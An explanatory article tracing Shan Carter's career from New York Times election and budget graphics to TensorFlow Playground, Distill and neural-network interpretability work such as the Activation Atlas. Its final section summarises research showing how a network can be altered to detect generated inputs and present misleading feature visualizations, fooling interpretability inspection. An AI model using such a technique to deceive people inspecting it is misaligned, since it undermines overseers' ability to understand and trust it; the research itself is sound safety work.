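# Shan Carter: from New York Times graphics to neural network interpretability

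## Who is Shan Carter, and what did Carter make at The New York Times?

Shan Carter is a designer and programmer who made interactive graphics for The New York Times and later researched the inner workings of neural networks. Carter worked at several California newspapers before joining The Times in about 2006. After The Times, Carter joined Google Brain, a machine learning research group at Google, and while there founded *Distill*, an online machine learning journal, with the researcher Chris Olah. Carter later worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that develop large AI models. Carter did nearly all of this work with colleagues, so bylines and co-workers' accounts are the best guide to which parts were Carter's.

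A neural network is a program made of layers of simple connected units, called neurons, with connection strengths learned from data. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by the strength of its connection, adds up the results and turns the sum into a single output number, its activation. The activations of many neurons together form an activation vector. A network that recognizes dogs stores what it has learned in its connection strengths, not in a description of a dog written by a programmer. A person can read every one of those strengths without knowing what any of them is for. Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network represents and computes internally.

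### The graphics desk

Carter entered journalism without attending journalism school. In a 2013 interview on the Data Stories podcast, *NYT Graphics and D3 with Mike Bostock and Shan Carter*, Carter described studying economics, working on the college paper and then staying in newspapers, learning mostly on the job.

The Times graphics department had close to 30 people at the time. They produced almost every map, chart and explanatory diagram in the printed paper, as well as those online. By Carter's estimate, a third of them worked mostly online, a third worked mostly in print, and the rest did both. A project usually began with a news event or a reporter's article, and the graphics editors then did their own research, reporting and writing. Carter estimated that finding and cleaning the data was almost half of the job.

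Carter's tool Mr. Data Converter handled a small part of that chore. It turns a table copied from Excel into formats that web programs can read, such as JSON and XML. Carter published the code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, as *shancarter/mr-data-converter*. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the repository to September 2010.

Carter worked from San Francisco with Mike Bostock, another graphics editor, while the rest of the department was in Manhattan. Because of the distance, they had somewhat longer projects than their colleagues, typically two to four weeks. Bostock had created D3, a free JavaScript library for drawing data on web pages. D3 ties each item in a dataset to an element on the page, such as a circle or a line. When the data change, the library determines which elements to add, change or remove, and the programmer decides how each group should look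 and move. D3 has no built-in chart style. Carter told Data Stories that it was the only such toolkit Carter had ever managed to use in published work, because the others were so rigid that they were recognizable in the finished graphic.

### 512 Paths to the White House

The best-known graphic Carter and Bostock made together appeared in the last days of the 2012 presidential race between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. A candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes to win, and nearly every state gives all its votes to whoever wins the state. The Times treated nine states as undecided. Each could go to either candidate, so there were 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 possible outcomes.

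Carter and Bostock drew these outcomes as a tree. It starts at a single point, splits in two for Florida, again for the next state, and so on down. They ended each branch as soon as one candidate had enough votes to win. Buttons above the tree let a reader award any state to either candidate and watch the tree shrink to the outcomes still possible.

IVN's *The Road to 270 Electoral Votes in 2012* reported NBC's count of the settled states, which gave Obama 237 votes and Romney 191, with 110 still open. According to a swing-state tally from American University, those 110 were in Florida (29), Ohio (18), North Carolina (15), Virginia (13), Wisconsin (10), Colorado (9), Iowa (6), Nevada (6) and New Hampshire (4). Counting every way these nine states could split gives 431 winning combinations for Obama, 76 for Romney and 5 ties. *Obama Has 431 Ways to Win, Romney Has 76 Ways to Win* (Rivas, 2012)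 reported the same figures from the graphic.

If Obama wins Florida, he has 266 electoral votes and needs only one of the other eight states, since even New Hampshire's 4 votes would bring him to 270. Romney would have to win all eight, which would give him 272. According to a note on the graphic, which FlowingData quoted, Romney had one path without Florida and 75 with it. The pruned tree needs only nine endings below an Obama win in Florida, eight for Obama and one for Romney, instead of the 256 in a full tree.

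In Daily Kos' *Paths to the White House* (2012), a Wisconsin reader gave Obama one likely state after another and noted how many paths Romney had left.

| State given to Obama | Obama's votes | Romney's remaining paths |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 237 | 76 |
| Wisconsin | 247 | 24 |
| Nevada | 253 | 9 |
| Ohio | 271 | 0 |

Each of the 512 combinations counts once, however unlikely it is, so Obama's 431 paths did not amount to an 84% chance of winning. The count did not include Nate Silver's forecasts, listed by the same reader, which gave Obama a 97% chance in Wisconsin and 28% in North Carolina. One commenter at FlowingData objected that people who did not already know how the states were leaning would be clicking at random. Bostock saw that prior knowledge as a strength. Readers had hunches about states where they lived or had family, and the hunches gave them a reason to explore.

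The project grew out of frustration with election coverage. Commentators would describe a scenario or two, and Carter kept losing track of them and wanted to know how many there were. The first version Carter saved had only buttons for the states and a line of text with the result. A tree followed early on. In OpenNews' *The NYT's Visual Election Outcome Explorer*, Bostock wrote that the design only worked once Carter had the idea of collapsing parts of the tree into "decision" nodes, the points at which somebody has won.

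Bostock recalled in the podcast that after hundreds of versions, the published graphic looked remarkably like the first tree. The main difference was emphasis. In the early tree, a decisive point such as an Obama win in both Florida and Ohio looked no more important than an obscure ending at the bottom, even though that result settles 128 of the 512 combinations. Carter and Bostock therefore weighted the tree so that the important parts stood out.

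Placing the nodes was fairly easy because D3 already had a layout method for trees. Animating them took more work. When a reader switches Virginia from one party to the other, part of the tree has to grow back while another part disappears, and the program has to match the pieces that the old and new trees share. Bostock worked this out on paper, with a small sample tree and eight different interactions. Carter contributed another element that Bostock singled out, a plain-English sentence describing the path nearest the reader's mouse. Bostock thought it also explained how the graphic worked.

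The statistician Roger Peng used the graphic on election night to follow what each state's result meant for the race, and called it extremely useful in *Developing the New York Times Visual Election Outcome Explorer* (2012). FlowingData noted that the Times brought the design back with new data for the 2020 election. That year, Kerry Rodden built a circular version of the tree, which appears in FlowingData's *Decision tree for the presidential election result* (2020).

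### How Carter worked

Carter and Bostock usually designed in code from the start, with the real data already loaded. Bostock argued in the interview that nobody can tell what a graphic will look like without the data, and that drawing real data by hand is so tedious that pencil and paper lose their advantage. Carter agreed. A year earlier, a Times colleague's blog post, chartsnthings' *Shan Carter (and an army of others) share some sketches* (2012), had reported Carter's blunter view that "mockups are for suckers."

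Carter followed the slogan loosely in practice. The post is about the paper's 2012 electoral map, and Carter developed much of the map's main visualization. Carter drew its early cartograms, maps that distort the size of states, by hand in Adobe Illustrator and then moved the positions into D3. Carter also told Data Stories about pasting screenshots of working prototypes into Illustrator to try out the placement of labels and buttons. The rule against mockups applied to the data, which is hard to imagine accurately, and much less to the elements around it.

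A second habit was to make many versions and choose among them. Carter credited Amanda Cox, a fellow graphics editor, with the department's mantra that it is easier to make a thousand graphics and pick the best than to make the best one straight away. This works only if each attempt takes so little effort that it can be thrown away. The electoral map went through a cartogram, a version with no geography, a version that grouped states by region and a pair of maps side by side. The team settled on sorting the states into bins, an idea Carter had been attached to since the 2008 election. Another 2012 graphic showed the changing votes of swing states. Cox had sketched the idea more than six months earlier, and chartsnthings' *Sketches from the swinging swing states* (2012) shows Cox, Carter and Bostock trying several other forms before returning to it.

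Carter denied that novelty was the aim of the experimenting. "512 Paths" got its unusual shape because Carter wanted to show every available path. Carter also thought that starting from a question, such as how to show every path, kept a designer oriented while making something nobody had seen before.

Carter also thought that time readers spent understanding the data was worthwhile, but that time spent learning how to use a graphic was more or less wasted. A complicated chart could therefore be justified if the subject needed it, but a confusing slider or too many buttons could not. Carter looked most keenly for complaints about controls, and valued praise from readers who responded to something they had learned more than a simple "wow".

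Some people who liked "512 Paths" never realized it was interactive, as Bostock noticed from their remarks. The buttons were white with a thin gray outline on a white page, and Bostock suspected that readers had skipped past them to the large tree in the middle, much as they skip past advertisements. It is unknown how many readers missed the buttons, because the department had no detailed measurements of how people used its graphics and relied on comments, emails and Twitter. Carter acknowledged that readers who found a graphic too difficult might have left without writing in. Missing the buttons probably did limited harm. Bostock said the team designed its graphics so that the main points were visible without a click, and a reader who never touched a button could still see how much depended on Florida.

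### Other graphics and awards

Besides the electoral college, Carter also covered the federal budget at The Times. In 2010 Carter and Cox made a graphic comparing Obama's new budget proposal with the previous year's, which appears in FlowingData's *Obama's budget proposal and incorrect forecasts* (2010). Two years later Carter and several colleagues made "Four Ways to Slice Obama's 2013 Budget Proposal." Each bubble stood for a piece of federal spending, green if it had grown since the previous year and red if it had shrunk. FlowingData's *Slicing Obama's 2013 budget proposal four ways* (2012) describes how readers could switch among four views of the budget while the same bubbles moved into new positions. This let readers follow one item across all four views, which would have been harder with separate charts.

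"How Obama Won Re-election" appeared the morning after the 2012 vote. Carter and Bostock made its main map, and about ten graphics editors put the whole piece together overnight from a plan Steve Duenes had sketched. chartsnthings' *Sketches for How Obama Won Re-election* (2012) traces the map to earlier Times maps and to a wind map by Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg.

The Society for News Design gave silver medals to "512 Paths" and the electoral map in its competition for digital work from that year, and an Award of Excellence to the budget bubbles, according to its *2012 Results* (2016). Carter and eleven Times colleagues, including Bostock and Cox, shared the 2013 Gerald Loeb Award for business journalism in the images and visuals category. The award honored five interactive graphics on the economy, including "What Percent Are You?" and "Who's Hurt by the Fiscal Impasse? You Decide."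 Carter was again among the Times winners in that category in 2014 and 2015.

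## How did Carter move from newspaper graphics to machine learning?

### TensorFlow Playground

In April 2016, Carter and Daniel Smilkov of Google released TensorFlow Playground, a web page on which anyone can build and train a small neural network without writing code. The page is named after TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, but doesn't use it. The team wrote a much smaller library that runs in a browser, and drew the network with D3, which Carter knew from The Times. TensorFlow's *Tinker With a Neural Network Right Here in Your Browser* credits Smilkov and Carter as the creators and D. Sculley, a Google colleague, with helping on the original idea.

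Carter had moved to Google by April 25, 2016, when FlowingData placed both of the tool's creators there. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017), a paper about the tool, lists a Google email address for Carter beside the date May 17, 2016. By September Carter was on the Google Brain team, which Carter and Chris Olah thanked as "our team" in an article that month.

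A visitor to the Playground sees a square of orange and blue points. Each point has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, from which the network predicts the point's color. The inputs are on the left, the output is on the right, and any hidden layers of neurons are in between. The lines between neurons are thick for strong connections, blue for positive weights and orange for negative ones. Pressing "play" starts the training. The program repeatedly compares the network's predictions with the true colors and adjusts every weight a little to reduce the error. A graph tracks the error on the training points and on a separate set of test points.

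Each neuron's box contains a small map of its output for every point in the square. The maps in the first layer usually show the square divided into two halves, and later maps show more complicated shapes built from those halves. This works because the network has only two basic inputs, which fit on a flat map. *Understanding neural networks with TensorFlow Playground* (Sato, 2016) explains the same ideas using the example of a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, which has 784 inputs.

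Visitors can change the data, the inputs, the number of layers and neurons, and training settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. Carter had been wary of controls at The Times, but they are a large part of the lesson in the Playground because each one represents a decision engineers make when they build a real network.

One of the datasets, XOR (short for "exclusive or"), shows why hidden layers are useful. In Google's (2016) source code, a point is blue if x₁ times x₂ is zero or more, and orange otherwise. Blue points therefore fill the top-right and bottom-left quarters of the square, and orange points fill the other two.

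A network without hidden layers computes one weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and predicts blue where the sum is positive and orange where it is negative. The border between blue and orange is therefore a straight line, and no straight line can separate these points by color. Classifying the blue points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) correctly requires w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0, which add up to 2b > 0. Classifying the orange points (1, −1) and (−1, 1) correctly requires w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which add up to 2b < 0. Since b can't be both positive and negative, more training will not help.

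The quickest fix is to switch on the product x₁x₂ as an extra input. Its sign gives the answer, so the network needs only a positive weight on it and zero weight on the other inputs.

A hidden layer lets the network find a solution from the two plain coordinates. Each hidden neuron divides the plane along its own straight line, and the output neuron combines the results. The hidden neurons also need a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Without one, the layers reduce to a single weighted sum again. According to the answers in Google's *Playground exercises*, two hidden ReLU neurons are too few for this dataset, but three can be enough. In a successful run, the three maps show a nearly vertical line, a nearly horizontal line and a diagonal. In some failed runs, the maps show that two of the neurons are duplicates, and the network does no better than it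 would with two neurons.

Smilkov and colleagues wanted to give beginners a feel for the geometry behind the equations and for the practical choices involved. Experts make many of those choices partly by intuition, which usually comes from programming and training many networks. The team's evidence that the tool helped was anecdotal, and they reported no test of whether people understood neural networks better after using it. Onlookers laughed and gasped as a network failed to sort a spiral of points, and Reddit users competed to solve the spiral and posted screenshots of their networks. The team also found the tool valuable in teaching, because the page's web address records the settings, so a teacher can share a prepared network as a link.

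### Articles on attention and handwriting

Olah, a Google Brain researcher, had written a popular series of illustrated essays on neural networks that helped inspire the Playground. In *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks*, Olah and Carter (2016) explained four ways to extend recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward. One gave the networks an external memory, and the others let them focus on parts of their input, do extra computation on some steps, or build simple programs.

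All of these extensions rely on attention. Training works by small adjustments, but choosing a single memory slot to read is all-or-nothing, so attention instead reads every slot to a different extent. If the slots hold M₁ to Mₙ and the attention weights a₁ to aₙ add up to 1, the network reads a₁M₁ + a₂M₂ + … + aₙMₙ. A small change in the weights produces a small change in the result, so training can gradually shift the weight toward the useful slots. However, the network has to process every slot at every step, so the amount of computation grows with the size of the memory. Olah and Carter shared the byline, and the article doesn't list their individual contributions.

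Carter's part is clearer in *Four Experiments in Handwriting with a Neural Network* (Carter, Ha and colleagues, December 2016). Carter wrote the article and created the interactive experiments in its first section. David Ha built the handwriting model and adapted it to run in a browser, Ian Johnson made the final diagrams of the model's activations, and Olah edited the article and contributed guidance and core ideas for the diagrams.

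The model predicts the next pen movement from the strokes so far. It mostly writes gibberish that looks like real handwriting. A single sample is hard to judge because chance plays a part in every stroke. Carter's experiments therefore draw 50 possible continuations, colored green where the model would have veered right of the chosen stroke and orange where it would have veered left. The lines bunch together where the model strongly favors one next stroke and spread out where many could follow. At one point they split between an "a" and a "g", and a few steps later they settle on a cursive "g". As in "512 Paths", Carter showed many possible outcomes at once.

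The article also examines 500 cells that work as the model's memory. Johnson's diagrams have one row for each cell and one column for each segment of the pen's path, with color showing the activation. The team sorted the rows with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together, which made some patterns easier to see. Many cells near the top responded to particular directions and curves. Cell 494 seemed to predict when the pen was about to lift, and cell 136 seemed to follow its horizontal position. The team identified these roles by looking at the diagrams, and did not report switching off cell 494, for instance, to check whether the model then stopped lifting the pen at the right moments.

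In the conclusion, Carter and colleagues accepted that neural networks deserved their reputation as black boxes, but attributed part of it to the software people usually run them in. Running the model in JavaScript, alongside the graphics code, let them try new ideas quickly. Carter had designed graphics in much the same way at The Times.

### *Distill*

Both articles appeared in *Distill*, which had started publishing informally before its official launch on March 20, 2017. ML Anthology's *Distill 2016* lists four articles from 2016, including a guide to t-SNE by Johnson, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas. In a launch-day announcement in the journal, Michael Nielsen (2017), a research fellow at YC Research and a member of *Distill*'s steering committee, described Olah and Carter as the founding editors and the key people behind the journal's vision and execution.

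Carter and Olah (2017) wrote in *Distill* that traditional journals could not publish interactive diagrams, so people who made them often got no academic credit. They announced the journal, along with prizes and tools for making interactive articles. Olah gave more personal reasons in a farewell post on the blog colah (2017). Explaining other people's discoveries had often felt less legitimate to Olah than research, and a personal blog gave Olah too much of the credit for joint work.

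A *Distill* article can include a working model, while a PDF can show only the results an author chose to print. Readers of the handwriting article can write something themselves and watch all 500 cells respond. Some later articles also linked to notebooks, web pages containing code that readers could run and change. Authors could also find gaps in their own thinking by building interactive diagrams, as Gabriel Goh did while making one for an article about momentum, a technique for speeding up training.

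*Distill*'s editors and outside reviewers posted their comments on articles as GitHub "issues", the site's format for reporting problems, and the whole review record became public when the article did. Readers could also raise problems after publication. Reviewers had to judge the communication and design as well as the science. According to *Distill*'s guide for authors, writing and illustrating an article often took more than 100 hours.

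Distill's editors (2018) reported in *Distill Update 2018* that the journal had drawn more than a million readers and 2.9 million views by August of that year. It had published only 12 papers, which averaged 23 citations each. That average would have put it in the top 2% of journals, but the editors called the comparison somewhat unfair, since a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish mostly influential work. About 3% of the people who viewed articles with links to notebooks had opened them, more than 6,000 readers in all.

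The prize did not go as well. Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid* advertised awards of $10,000, and Olah contributed $25,000 to the prize fund. The editors received 59 entries, including lecture series many hours long, and had no good way to judge them. They had still not awarded the 2018 prize that August, and blamed this partly on their own perfectionism.

### "Research Debt"

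Two days after the launch, the founders published *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), the essay behind the project. According to its contribution note, Olah was the main writer and Carter was the illustrator.

The essay compares learning a research field to climbing a mountain. Each generation adds new results to the top, so newcomers have a longer climb. Olah and Carter argued that much of this difficulty, which people tend to accept as a necessary part of progress, is unnecessary and comes from ideas that nobody has explained or digested properly. They called this research debt, after the "technical debt" that programmers build up when they write code in a hurry.

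The main argument is that an author explains an idea only once, but a bad explanation makes extra work for every reader. If each of N researchers spends a hours explaining their own work and b hours understanding each colleague's, each spends roughly a + bN hours in total. As the field grows, understanding other people's work takes up most of that time. An author who spends ten extra hours on a paper and saves each of 100 readers half an hour has saved a net 40 hours. When following everyone else takes too much effort, researchers move into narrower specialties and the field fragments.

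Olah and Carter argued that good explanation, or distillation, often means finding a better notation, picture or way of thinking, not just polishing the prose. This can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, so they doubted that researchers could leave it to less skilled people or to one person writing a textbook.

In the essay, Olah and Carter asked why so few researchers do this work. They thought many people would like to distill research but lacked role models, training and a career path, because their colleagues didn't count it as a real contribution. Some researchers may also want their results to look difficult, but Olah and Carter did not think this was the main reason. The a + bN formula reflects the same problem, since the author does the extra work and the readers get most of the benefit. The essay has no data on how much time poor explanations waste,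 or on whether more recognition would lead to better ones.

### Criticism and closure

In June 2018 Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, questioned *Distill*'s independence in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher*. Carter and Olah had called the journal an independent organization, but Anderson found no sign of a separate legal entity and noted that Google owned the web domain. Anderson counted 26 authors, of whom 21 worked at Google and 12 were editors of the journal. Anderson seems to have counted bylines, since the 12 included six for Olah, five for Carter and one for Arvind Satyanarayan, who had recently joined as an editor. Anderson liked the idea of reviewing papers on GitHub, but was tempted to dismiss *Distill* as a "corporate vanity journal" and advised it to separate from Google. The editors and a board member did not answer Anderson's emails.

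The blog downes.ca defended *Distill*, describing The Scholarly Kitchen as largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies and arguing that people already took the journal seriously without the usual layers of management.

*Distill*'s editors addressed part of the problem in their update that August, without mentioning Anderson. They acknowledged that conflicts of interest were common in such a small community. Their rules barred editors from reviewing their own papers and called for a temporary outside editor instead. The rules did not address how many articles came from Google.

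The workload was a problem too. The editors were volunteers, and helping authors with their writing and diagrams could take 20 to 80 hours per article. They also had to decide whether to accept the articles they had helped with. They dropped the mentoring policy in 2018, but *Distill Hiatus* (Distill's editorial team, 2021) still described burnout and slow reviews. On July 2, 2021, the team announced a one-year break that could be extended, which later became indefinite. Olah and three others, not including Carter, drafted the announcement.

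The editors had also changed their minds about what a journal could achieve. They had founded *Distill* expecting academic recognition to lead to more work of this kind. By 2021 they thought that open-minded institutions would value a good article wherever it appeared, and that publication in *Distill* would not make conservative ones value it more. They now saw the main obstacles as the effort involved and the rarity of people with both scientific and design skills. This was a significant revision of "Research Debt", which had put much of the blame on lack of recognition.

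The editors also answered the complaint about articles by editors. They said that few people made interactive articles, so naturally some of those who did also ran the journal, and that they had turned down several of their own pieces to avoid looking corrupt. They now recommended that most authors publish on their own websites, using *Distill*'s free template. They decided against finding new people to run the journal because they wanted to preserve its original character.

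In *Distilling Research at Scale*, Hamidah Oderinwale (2025) judged that *Distill* had made a valuable contribution to machine learning but still had no successor. Each article needed a visualization expert, a web developer and a subject specialist, and the journal had not made its methods easy enough for others to copy. Oderinwale proposed a shared library of interactive diagrams that researchers could reuse in their own papers instead of building every explanation from scratch.

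## How did Carter use interfaces to explore what neural networks learn?

Between 2017 and 2019, Carter helped write three *Distill* articles about interfaces to the inner workings of neural networks. Carter's role grew from making diagrams for an essay with Michael Nielsen to leading work on the Activation Atlas, a map of what an image classifier had learned.

### The essay with Michael Nielsen

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, Carter and Nielsen (2017) proposed a field called artificial intelligence augmentation, in which people use AI systems to build new tools for human thought. Nielsen drafted the text and Carter developed the interactive diagrams, with considerable input from Nielsen. They worked out the ideas together in conversation.

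Their main example is a tool for altering fonts. A 64-by-64-pixel picture of one letter takes 4,096 numbers to describe. James Wexler trained a generative model that produces the picture from 40 numbers. All the possible settings of those numbers make up the model's latent space, and each point in that space gives a different font. The model learned from more than 50,000 fonts collected from the web and can also produce fonts that were not among them.

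To make a font bolder, the tool averages the 40-number latent vectors of several bold fonts to get **b**, and those of several non-bold fonts to get **n**. The difference, **b** − **n**, is the "bolding vector", an example of an attribute vector. If another font has latent vector **z**, the model can draw a bolder version from **z** + t(**b** − **n**), where t controls how bold it is. The real program adds the vectors in a slightly more complicated way, because all latent vectors in this model must have the same length. Visitors can make their own attribute vector by dragging five to ten sans-serif fonts into one box and five to ten serif fonts into another.

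When the font tool makes a capital "A" bolder, it moves the crossbar down and thickens the inner edges more slowly than the outer ones, much as professional designers do. If it only thickened the lines, the enclosed space at the top would soon fill in. The model learned this rule from the examples without anyone programming it.

Carter and Nielsen acknowledged that the results were crude. Heavier letters had rough edges, serifs began to disappear, and many capital "Q"s had no tail. The two also doubted that one bolding vector could suit every font, since designers embolden serif and sans-serif fonts differently. Models could learn biases along with design rules. In some models of faces, adding a "smile" vector also made people look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training photographs. Developers can often correct a bias they know about, but Carter and Nielsen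 saw no way to be sure that an audit would find every one.

In the essay, Carter and Nielsen distinguished between handing a mental task to a computer, such as choosing the best move in a game of Go, and using a computer to learn new ways of thinking. Photoshop users, for instance, can plan an edit in terms of layers and the clone stamp, ideas they would not have had without the program. Carter and Nielsen considered the second use more profound and hoped that people would absorb operations like "bolder" in the same way. They did not test whether the font tool changed how anyone thought.

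Bret Victor, an interface designer who had worked at Apple, read a draft and strongly disagreed with it. In *Is this the civilization we really want?*, Victor (2017) argued that a tool augments intelligence only if its users end up understanding the subject better. The model may have learned to preserve the space inside an "A", but a user who receives a bolder letter may never notice that rule. Victor cited Alan Kay's comparison between a bicycle, which amplifies the rider's effort, and a car, which lets the driver's muscles wither.

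Victor's objection was good. In the published essay, Carter and Nielsen conceded that the rule was only implicit in the model, and that a better tool would find such rules and show them to the user. Victor thought the tool gave ugly fonts to people who didn't know any better. Carter and Nielsen thanked him for feedback but kept the claim that it helped ordinary people explore "the space of meaningful fonts".

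Carter and Nielsen also disagreed with Victor about creativity. They thought generative tools were promising for everyday craft, which they described as largely "competent recombination" of existing practices. Victor found this description misleading and thought few creative people would recognize their work in it. Carter and Nielsen were less sure that the tools could help anyone invent a new style, since a perfectly trained model of one common type would only reproduce the kinds of images in its training data. They suggested that imperfect models might be more useful to artists, and that a tool could deliberately take users outside the latent space. They also pointed to pix2pix, which turns outlines into realistic pictures. People who gave it outlines unlike any in its training data got surprising results, including a cat made of bread.

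Carter and Nielsen defended interfaces that seem strange at first. When Richard Feynman presented his diagrams of the interactions of light and matter in 1948, the audience was mystified and preferred Julian Schwinger's more conventional algebra, but physicists later found the diagrams more powerful. Carter and Nielsen argued that an interface built from familiar parts is fine for mundane tasks but does little to deepen understanding.

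This is mostly compatible with what Carter told Data Stories in 2013, that time spent learning to use a graphic was more or less wasted, though the two views seem to clash. Carter had already defended complicated charts for complicated subjects and said novelty was not the goal, and the essay also rejects strangeness for its own sake. The views differ on whether learning the controls is worthwhile, because a newspaper reader may spend only a few minutes with a graphic and gains little from mastering its buttons, while a designer might use the font tool for years and is supposed to benefit from learning its operations. The essay's wording is mainly Nielsen's, so the interview is a more direct guide to Carter's own opinions.

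### *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*

Three months later, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) presented interfaces that combined two established techniques. The researchers used InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes.

The first technique, feature visualization, shows what a neuron responds to. A program usually starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase the neuron's activation, until a recognizable pattern such as a floppy ear appears. The second, attribution, estimates how much a neuron contributed to a result. The team multiplied the neuron's activation by how much the score for a class would rise per unit of added activation. If a neuron had an activation of 3, and each extra unit would add 0.2 to the score for "Labrador retriever", its attribution would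 be 0.6.

The team's interfaces combined feature visualization with attribution, showing a picture of the floppy ear together with its estimated effect on the classification "Labrador retriever". Users needed both because feature visualization doesn't show whether the ear affected the classification, and attribution only gives a number for a neuron whose role is unknown. Users could also trace contributions from one hidden layer to another. A layer has far too many neurons to inspect one by one, so another interface combined neurons that were active together into a small number of groups.

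Olah and colleagues devoted a section to whether people should trust these interfaces. Some neurons responded to more than one thing, such as cats and cars, so a single picture could be misleading. Other researchers had found many attribution methods unreliable, but the team thought attribution between neighboring layers was more reliable.

Arvind Satyanarayan built most of the final interfaces, with "extensive design input and polish" from Carter, who also contributed to the text. The statement of contributions doesn't list Carter among those who developed the main concepts. Ludwig Schubert was one of Lucid's three main authors; the team used this software to visualize the network.

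### The Activation Atlas

The interfaces in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* explained one photograph at a time. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) wanted an overview of the combinations of neurons that InceptionV1 commonly used. They compared individual neurons to letters of the alphabet, which show much less of what English can express than words do.

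Carter ran most of the experiments and wrote most of the text. Zan Armstrong helped with the writing and the interactive diagrams, and Schubert gave technical help and analyzed the results of the final tests. Ian Johnson inspired the original idea and gave advice. Olah made essential technical contributions and wrote substantial parts of the text.

The team made an atlas of a layer in five steps:

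1. They ran one million random images from the network's training data through the network. It applies the same neurons to hundreds of overlapping patches of each image, and the team kept the activation vector for one random patch per image. A vector might contain 512 numbers.
2. They used UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar vectors close together, to give each vector a position on a flat map.
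3. They drew a grid over the map.
4. They averaged the original activation vectors of all the points in each grid cell.
5. They used feature visualization to generate an image for each average, adjusting the pixels until the network's activations pointed in roughly the same direction as the average.

They also labeled each cell with the class it most supported, as estimated by attribution.

In the atlas of one middle layer, animal heads appear at the top left. Further down, they give way to fur, then to legs and feet, then to bare ground, beaches and water. Writing, people and fruit have their own regions. The cells showing water support the labels "starfish" and "sea lion" as well as "seashore", even though they show no animals. The network apparently uses the background as evidence for what is in the picture.

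The team also compared layers. In the middle layer, sand and water occupy separate regions that both support the class "sandbar". In a later layer, a single region combines them.

A fireboat example shows how the network can build a class from parts. In a layer some way before the end, the team dimmed every cell that didn't support "fireboat". The remaining regions contained windows, cranes and water. The windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", and buildings also point toward a streetcar, but water helps to identify a fireboat. Carter and colleagues said they had picked these regions by hand to keep the example short.

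Next, they looked for mistakes by comparing pairs of similar classes. For "grey whale" and "great white shark", they arranged the generated images from left to right by which class each supported more. One image on the shark side looked like the red stitching on a baseball. The team suspected that the network used the same detector for baseball stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. They pasted a small picture of a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the answer became "baseball".

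In another comparison, an image linked to "steam locomotive" appeared among the evidence for "scuba diver", perhaps because its round, shiny metal resembled an air tank. Noodles supported "wok" over "frying pan", but adding them to a photograph of a frying pan had a weaker effect. The team thought this made sense because the noodles had appeared closer to the middle of that comparison.

The team then tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the network's classification to the intended class in about two out of five images. In the best case, when the team chose the most effective corner and patch size for each image, they did so in about half. The team also tried patches of random noise to check that the picture patches weren't working merely by covering part of the original object.

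These tests are stronger evidence than the diagrams in Carter's handwriting article, because Carter and colleagues used the atlas to make a prediction and then checked it by changing the network's input. In the handwriting article, the team inferred what cells did by looking at the diagrams. The new results do not prove that a single detector responds to both baseballs and sharks' teeth, because adding a picture of a baseball changes many activations at once. The team tested only one network and noted that many comparisons revealed no useful patches. Other researchers had used computers to design far more effective patches, whereas people found these by studying the atlas.

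Carter and colleagues listed several other limitations. An atlas can contain only the kinds of activations found in its sample, although a sample of 100,000 was often enough. Similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of different layers, and atlases of two slightly different networks are hard to compare. The projection method and its settings can change the map, and large grid cells can average away important features. A smooth path across the map, such as one from water to rocky cliffs, may not be smooth in the original activation space. The team also tried grouping the vectors without a map but judged, subjectively, that the resulting images were harder to interpret.

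### Later tests of feature visualization

The atlas is based on the assumption that generated images help people understand activations. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They generated images with the method that Olah, Schubert and Alexander Mordvintsev had published in *Distill* in 2017. Participants saw reference images for one of the network's detectors and had to choose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with generated images and 92% with real photographs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Photographs also helped more in a second experiment with 23 people, in which experts did no better than beginners.

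The test may have favored photographs because the participants were making predictions about photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mainly want to know how a network handles real images. They also acknowledged that choosing photographs with very high or very low activations made the task easy, so people might do worse on photographs with less extreme activations.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues gave people a harder task. They covered part of a photograph with a square in one of two places and asked which version would activate a detector more strongly. People were right about 68% of the time with generated images and 60% of the time with no reference images. With photographs and the other alternatives, they were right 66 to 67% of the time, so generated images had no clear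 advantage over them.

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues raised a more basic problem by showing that a network can be altered to produce misleading feature visualizations. They built a small circuit that detected whether an input was a real photograph or a generated image and changed the network's behavior accordingly. Feature visualization could then show the *Mona Lisa* for a neuron that responded to something else in real photographs. Making all the visualizations in the last layer of InceptionV1 misleading reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

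Few people would alter a network in this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. They generated an image for each class and compared its activations with those from real photographs. Throughout the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations for a generated cat were about as different from those for real cats as the activations for a photograph of an airplane were. The match improved in the last third. They recommended using feature visualization to explore ideas but not to confirm them. They also recommended always combining it with other methods, such as looking at real examples, and Olah's team had likewise advised combining methods.

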